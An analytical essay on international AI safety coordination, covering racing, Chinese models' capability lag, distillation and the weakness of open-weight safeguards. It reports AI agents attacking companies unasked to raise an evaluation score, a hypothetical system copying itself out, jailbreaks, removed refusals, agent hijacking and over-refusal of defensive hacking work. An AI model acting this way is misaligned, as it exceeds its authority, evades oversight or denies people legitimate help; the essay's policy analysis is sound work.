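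An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that new dangers appear first at the leading developers. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer by themselves, broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the agents as trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests (Fortune, 2026), and the damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

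The developer in this case was a leading American company with closed models. An allied standard that prevented a repeat would remove a real danger, even if it had no effect in China. But Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which fits the idea that every sufficiently capable system is a separate hazard.

The two ideas are compatible if the danger changes over time. At first, only the leader's systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so the leader's conduct decides the outcome. Once followers reach the same level, they add their own risks to the leader's, unless the leader's systems have made everyone safer by then. Allied standards can therefore do more to reduce the risk of loss of control than the risk of misuse, at least while allied developers are ahead.

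Adding up the risks can still exaggerate the total. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula for independent hazards when one developer has several AI systems, because the developer may notice a failed attempt and react. For example, if it catches one system competently trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, it can monitor the others more closely or shut them all down.

Companies can also learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident forced the company to pause its own training, and Amodei urged every frontier developer to behave as if it had happened to them. Outside developers can learn from such accidents too, but only if they hear about them and take them seriously.

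Sometimes no single developer is at fault. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a scenario in which one group deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system finds and uses the algorithm, and becomes too powerful for people to stop. Each group's work might have passed a safety test on its own. Neither how careful the leading developer is nor the sum of the separate risks accounts for this danger, and an allied safety test could miss it if the algorithm came from a developer outside the alliance.

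### Alignment methods and defensive tools

Alignment research has some features of a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to train an AI system not to deceive people, nobody else has to rediscover it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* relies partly on the hope that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. Amodei adds that job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice can tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. This mechanism is most plausible among companies that compete for the same staff, and is little help in predicting whether a start-up in Hangzhou would follow.

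A published safety method protects people only where developers use it. If an accident at any one developer could be catastrophic, a developer that ignores the method can still cause a catastrophe. The method has to be discovered only once, as in a best-shot problem, but safety then depends on every developer using it, as with a weakest link.

How much the least careful developer matters depends largely on the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example. Building nothing more powerful than the AI of 2010 would be safe, but many developers would refuse because the benefits of going further are so large. Jensen and colleagues note that the tax may be zero or negative where customers want only safe products. Few people, for example, would buy a self-driving car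 that performed well but crashed often. Safety methods that customers demand should spread without a treaty, but those that make a model slower or less useful probably won't.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that work to make AI more reliable, or to understand its internal workings, can also make it more capable. The safety methods that developers have the strongest selfish reasons to adopt may therefore be the ones their governments most want to keep from rivals. They think that tests, incident procedures and tools for detecting harmful content are easier to separate from capabilities. Those may be safer to share with outside developers, though these developers may be less eager to use them.

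Relying on one best method is also risky. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that safety techniques may share weaknesses and fail together. If every developer used the same technique and it had a hidden flaw, the careful ones would be no safer than the rest.

Defensive tools don't depend on developers in the same way. A software patch or a vaccine works against an attack whichever model the attacker used. One company or country can invent the tool, as under the best-shot rule. Hospitals, banks and power companies then have to install the patch, and people have to take the vaccine. Their efforts may add up, or one unpatched system may let an attacker into an entire network. Either way, outside developers don't have to cooperate, so defensive tools can help below the protected band, where safeguards on closed models achieve little. One allied example is the White House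 framework's early access for companies that run critical infrastructure.

### Racing

Slowing a race requires what Barrett calls mutual restraint, such as developers not training a more powerful model until they know how to control it. The developer that holds back bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit.

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions. The study finds these ratings consistent with competition that discourages precaution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger that racing developers impose on others as a separate part of the racing problem.

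After the Hugging Face incident, experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it might fall behind less cautious rivals. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

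A single outside developer can undermine restraint among allied companies, much as a weakest link would, but only if it is close enough to the frontier. Suppose the allied leader pauses at 90 on a capability scale while an outside follower at 75 gains 2.5 points a month. The follower catches up after six months and then sets the pace for everyone. If the follower is years behind, the allied companies can slow down for a long time without losing the lead.

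It also has to be able to make progress without the leaders. *America First* makes an openly speculative case that slowing American releases might slow everyone's, if other countries' models depend heavily on what American models have already made public. In the example, a follower that got half its progress from what the leader made public would gain only 1.25 points a month after the leader paused, and need twelve months to catch up. If it got all its progress from that source, it would never catch up.

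Anthropic's statement supports part of this idea. Anthropic claims that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't help them match or surpass it. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation. Nobody has shown how much outside developers' progress would stop if the leading developers slowed down, so for now allied restraint looks like a way to gain time.

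Extending restraint to China is politically difficult. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes that democratic countries coordinate with each other and with authoritarian governments, with close monitoring of compliance. It also recommends that the United States not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China has less reason to slow down under an agreement if it expects the other side to use the time to stay ahead.

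### How earlier writers classified AI safety

Writers who applied the theory of public goods to AI reached different answers, partly because they were classifying different things. In 2016, AI Impacts considered a future in which governments, not companies, build superintelligent AI. It classified the technical problem as one of single best effort and the race as one of mutual restraint. Mutual restraint also covered a second danger, that a country might build a safe superintelligence and keep the benefits for itself.

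Another argument is that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, is a weakest-link problem. A hostile superintelligence might need to appear only once, because it could then shut down every project capable of opposing it. The country or group that cared least about safety would be most likely to build it. The same argument applies to engineered pandemics, and Barrett similarly classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem.

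If the first superintelligence were safe, it might stop anyone from building a dangerous one, which would make AI safety a best-shot problem. A device that could make a vaccine for any virus within seconds would do the same for pandemic defence. The disagreement with AI Impacts is therefore mostly about whether a careful project can expect to build superintelligence first. Neither position gives much weight to a long period with several powerful systems, where each developer adds its own risk.

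Blomquist and colleagues (2025) classified safety measures rather than catastrophes. They treated common standards for safety assessments as an aggregate-effort problem, and noted that developers could undermine those standards by moving to places with lighter rules. They treated basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest-link problem. They classed breakthroughs, such as mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended, as a single-best-shot problem.

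This approach avoids applying a single label to all of AI safety. But it has no separate category for mutual restraint, although the paper discusses the temptation to race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting but both end up worse off if both defect. It also leaves open which kind of measure matters most for a particular catastrophe. For example, a breakthrough in alignment does not stop a terrorist from using a model that obeys its user perfectly.

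| Danger or task | Rule that fits best | What allied-only standards achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by individuals or groups | Weakest link among models capable enough for the attack | Protect the band above the best model that attackers can misuse, until that model improves |
| Misuse by a government with its own developer | The strongest model on each side | Nothing directly |
| Loss of control, if the first powerful system settles the matter | The leader's level of safety | Remove most of the risk if a careful ally stays ahead |
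| Loss of control, if every capable system is a hazard | Roughly the sum of the risks | Remove the allied share |
| Finding and using alignment methods | Best shot for discovery; every developer matters for use | Supply methods that outsiders may or may not adopt |
| Building defences | Best shot for invention; sum or weaker link for installation | Reduce harm even from outsiders' models, where defenders install the tools |
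| Racing | Mutual restraint | Gain time until an outsider catches up |

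## How far behind the leading American models are Chinese models?

In mid-2026, most independent tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and autumn rankings suggest a wider gap. The longer this lag, the more time allied safeguards and any allied slowdown can gain.

A capability lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a follower that performs equally well. To measure it, testers first have to decide what "equally well" means across many different tests.

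### From test scores to months

The American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI (2026) explains it in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is:

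p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point lead that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 9 percentage points on an easier task that DeepSeek's model solves 90% of the time, because GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time.

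CAISI estimated the lag by finding when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, from August 2025, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

A single scale hides differences between subjects. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in coding and still trail elsewhere. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and different weights would give a different estimate of the lag. Its version of the method also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The research group Epoch AI's index instead estimates how well each test separates them.

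### What the government institutes found

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 much further in some subjects than in others. It scored 96% or 97% on each of three sets of mathematics competition problems, about the same as GPT-5.5. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, CAISI estimated its score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

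PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers have little chance to train on the questions. DeepSeek's own published results come from other tests, and CAISI says those results would put the model about level with American models only two months older. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it is less likely to have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

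DeepSeek's own estimate of its model's standing was more modest than its test results. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company's technical paper, which says the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek and the American government both thought the model lagged, but their estimates differed by two to five months.

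Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. Scores also depend on how a model is prompted, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

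The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

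The institute also ran The Last Ones, a longer test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test is therefore longer than the institute's headline figure of four to seven months.

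In 2025, the institute measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September. It thinks its newer tests may slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. But the shorter lag does not show that open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute has seen.

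In July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, into the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

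| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench figure is an average reported by The Decoder. CAISI's own assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points mean little. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than 17/32 of the work.

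Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable American models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The task was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the American models, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

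### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) instead compared open with closed models from any country, and covered only the months since January 2026. The same comparison had shown a three-month lag in October 2025.

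Some Chinese models are not open. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid API. A stronger Qwen model, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Eight months is therefore the best estimate of this model's lag, but the true lag could be very different, because the uncertainty range for its score runs from 147 to 159. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 159.4.

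The choice of index matters even more for Kimi K3. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index was agent tasks and short coding problems, which suited Kimi K3. Moonshot reported 35 tests in its announcement, but none in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the subjects that matter most for misuse.

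| Measurement | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---:|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI's index | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | about 8 |
| scaling01, using Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

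News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence of 9% for May and 6% for June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. These figures depend on how hard the tests are. If two models both score above 95% on a mathematics test, their scores will be close however much the models differ on harder work.

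How far behind Chinese models appear depends partly on the tests used. In late October, Artificial Analysis replaced its tests, adding realistic software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that are not public. In the new ranking, as 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been fourth under the old tests. 祁, who works in the AI industry, thinks the old tests hid part of the gap. That seems likely, since CAISI found in May that DeepSeek was close behind on familiar tests but far behind on private ones. But because the tests changed, the new ranking can't show how much the gap itself has grown since the summer.

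### What a lag of several months means

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete half the time, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a factor of:

2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2 to 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8

If the leading models can do a task that takes a person 20 hours, the followers can do one that takes five to nine hours. This estimate is rough because it combines METR's measure of mostly software work with the British institute's measure of hacking.

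A lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability grows, because each month matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind the leader can do tasks half as long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a model only five months behind can do tasks less than 40% as long.

All of the lags above measure how long ago a leading model was as good as the follower is now. Defenders need to know how long followers will take to become as good as the leader is now, which can be very different. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind closed models, with a gap of eight points on its index. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, open models would need about seven months to gain eight points.

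Chinese models may take even longer to match Mythos Preview. By extending the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 estimated that one would do so in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a lag of just under nine months. These estimates extrapolate from a few models, and Mythos Preview's place on the scale is itself an estimate.

Release dates also don't account for models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 suspects that American companies are holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities, and that their safety testing adds about another month. If so, the gap between what American and Chinese developers can build is wider than the gap between their public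 models, although the public gap is the one that matters for misuse by outsiders.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions or tasks, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model's service, but not its weights. Some people also use the term for having the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers.

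American companies say that Chinese developers have used American models' output to train their own on a huge scale. CFR describes allegations of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million interactions with Anthropic's Claude models. In July, Anthropic cited the charge in calling for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) supports at least the claim that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

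Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching-up distillation explains. On the old Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain that, but catching up is also easier than leading, because the leaders have already shown what works. Chinese developers may also have aimed their training at well-known tests, and the two that improved fastest may have made lucky bets.

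Chinese developers have clearly made advances of their own. McGuire, who accuses DeepSeek of aggressive distillation, still credits it with a new design that lets V4 handle very long texts with a fraction of the computation V3 needed. American developers have also borrowed from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that they have built products on Chinese open models.

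The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. American models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers might see few attacks to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

Better evidence may come as Chinese developers find it harder to get American models' outputs and advanced chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent distillation have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these efforts, according to an unnamed source. In the same month, the American government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot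 expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says the lag could be up to nine months. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing chips and how much to losing American models' outputs.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, researchers and data from those that depend on the United States. Besides distillation, the second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to speed up research. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's lag doesn't reveal.

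If Chinese progress does depend on allied developers' work, allied rules on release and security could slow it and reduce the danger from companies the rules don't bind. The argument that allied-only standards leave most of the risk untouched omits this effect, which would be small if most Chinese progress is homegrown.

### How capable is capable enough?

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that governments should judge the danger from Chinese AI by what the models can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A model that can carry out a hacking campaign by itself is a threat even if an American model would do it better. Remler thinks focusing on the gap makes policymakers complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Remler also wants the American government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours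 of each advanced Chinese release, because its earlier assessments came out weeks or months late.

In testing, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, but it could still sometimes break into a small, badly defended company network without human help, once someone had given it a way in. Companies with such networks are no safer because American models succeed more often.

An absolute standard is harder to apply because someone has to decide which test result means a model is dangerous. In cybersecurity, that threshold also changes as defenders improve. An attack that works today may fail after a software update, so a model with fixed abilities can become less dangerous over time. The gap still matters for the most demanding attacks, which only the leading models can help with.

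The first premise, that outside developers are capable enough to matter, is therefore fairly well supported for attacks on weakly defended computers. The evidence is much thinner for catastrophes. Being able to attack one small network is far short of being able to cause mass casualties or very large economic damage. The British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results, and CAISI's science tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

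## Are the least guarded models Chinese, open-weight, or neither?

The second premise of the argument is that outside developers guard their models less well than allied developers do. Published tests mostly support this, but the best of them compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. The gap might therefore come from Chinese developers taking less care or from the release of the weights. If it comes from the release, an American company that released its best model would create the same gap. Remler calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to American national security and counts open weights among its features, which leaves it unclear how much of the threat comes from the models being Chinese and how much from their weights being open.

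### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. A filter, usually a smaller AI model, can block a dangerous request before it reaches the main model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also keep records, notice a customer whose harmless-looking requests add up to an attack, and close the account. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once.

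None of this has to happen once someone has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model on their own computer. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help much, since the old one stays in circulation. Companies that host open-weight models can still run filters, but nobody can make every user go through such a company. Honest users often value this independence because, as UK AISI notes, they can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

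A model's weights include the refusals its developer trained into it, but removing them takes only minutes in some cases, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. One person can remove them and share the altered copy, so an attacker doesn't need the skill to do it. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make a virus. The model answered, which shows that the refusals were gone but not that the answer would have worked.

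MacCarthy objects that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed model's developer has more chances to prevent that, because customers have to fine-tune the model through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect their training data or turn them away. Distillation produces a new model, which may well be weaker than the original.

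Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how temporary a developer's control can be. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them almost freely, so anyone could run the model without the screening and monitoring. American practice differs mainly in that the limits last longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are most capable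 of hacking.

### How well Chinese models refuse dangerous requests

CAISI first tested the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

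The results were very different when CAISI gave the model tasks without stating a harmful purpose. On ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn browser flaws into attacks, CAISI counted the messages before a model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused within the 300-message limit. Its safeguards therefore seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do, and an attacker can easily leave out the motive.

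In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result measures how readily the models answered, not how useful their answers were.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive-hacking and dual-use biology task (dual-use work can serve both legitimate and harmful ends) set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. These results are consistent with CAISI's, since the refusals CAISI recorded were responses to openly malicious requests. Some refusals are also undesirable, because a model that refuses all hacking-related work is useless to the people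 who defend computer networks.

Tests of GLM-5.3 gave similar results, despite Z.ai's extra precautions. The security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the exact figures deserve some caution, though Irregular's results also suggest that the model's safeguards are weak.

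Weak safeguards matter more on a model that is capable of carrying out an attack. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

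None of these tests can separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of releasing the weights. CAISI tested the American models through their developers' services, with the filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker faces, but GLM-5.2 might have done better on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI also had versions of three American models with the filters off, but used them only to measure capability. Testing their refusals would have shown how much of the American advantage comes from training rather than filters.

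Comparing the Chinese models with one another is more informative, because CAISI ran them all in the same way. GLM-5.2 resisted both jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the others. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted attack longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. So developers can differ a good deal in how well they guard their models, even if they are from the same country and release their models in the same way. Resistance to hijacking is also more likely than refusals to remain after a model's open release, because it protects the user, who has no reason to remove it.

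### Nine releases out of 857

In October, SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, reported that only nine of 857 Chinese model releases had received a public risk assessment before launch. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) says SemiAnalysis reviewed releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

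SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results that it could match to a particular version of a model, counting results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It found them for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Nine of these, or 1.1% of all releases, had results by launch, and 16 got them later, after a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. For 813 releases, SemiAnalysis found no published results.

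The documents published with the nine releases only loosely qualify as risk assessments. Only three covered hacking or biological capabilities, which are the ones most relevant to catastrophe. Counting only those gives three in 857, or about 0.35%. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3's document came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

The percentage may also overstate the problem, because it counts a leading model the same as an early one from 2021 that could hardly have helped anyone cause a catastrophe. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. But newer models don't do much better, since 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no published results either.

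The study covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show how much worse they are than American ones. Most of the safety policies METR counted are American and none are Chinese, which suggests that publication depends partly on nationality. Even so, publishing a result lets outsiders see how well a developer has guarded its model but adds no safeguards.

### Badly guarded models inside the alliance

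The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both sides. For its summer edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. An average of 0.65 earned an F, and 0.87 earned a D-.

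| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
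| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one point, but the American companies differ from each other by up to two points. Z.ai and Alibaba scored better than xAI, and every Chinese company scored better than Mistral, which is based in the European Union, the ally with the strictest AI law. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

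The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check the results. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral. That grade includes safety benchmarks and protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, but also privacy and military use, so it only partly measures how well a model resists misuse. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not safety leadership of their own.

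The index is limited evidence for the second premise. A company can score badly without having the least guarded model, because many indicators concern policies, governance and openness. The experts chose their own weights, and the differences among the three failing companies are too small to mean much. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for models.

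Tests of individual models confirm that closed American ones can be badly guarded too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses, whereas Z.ai can't fix them in copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. Until xAI and Google do so, an attacker who knows a working jailbreak can use a capable American model with few effective safeguards.

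American companies also release open-weight models, which the White House framework exempts. MacCarthy lists Meta and the start-up Reflection AI among these companies. Neither CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards nor UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models included an American open-weight model. Including one would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of nationality from that of open release. An American model might have stronger trained refusals, but a person with the weights could still remove them.

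### Accidents with closed American models

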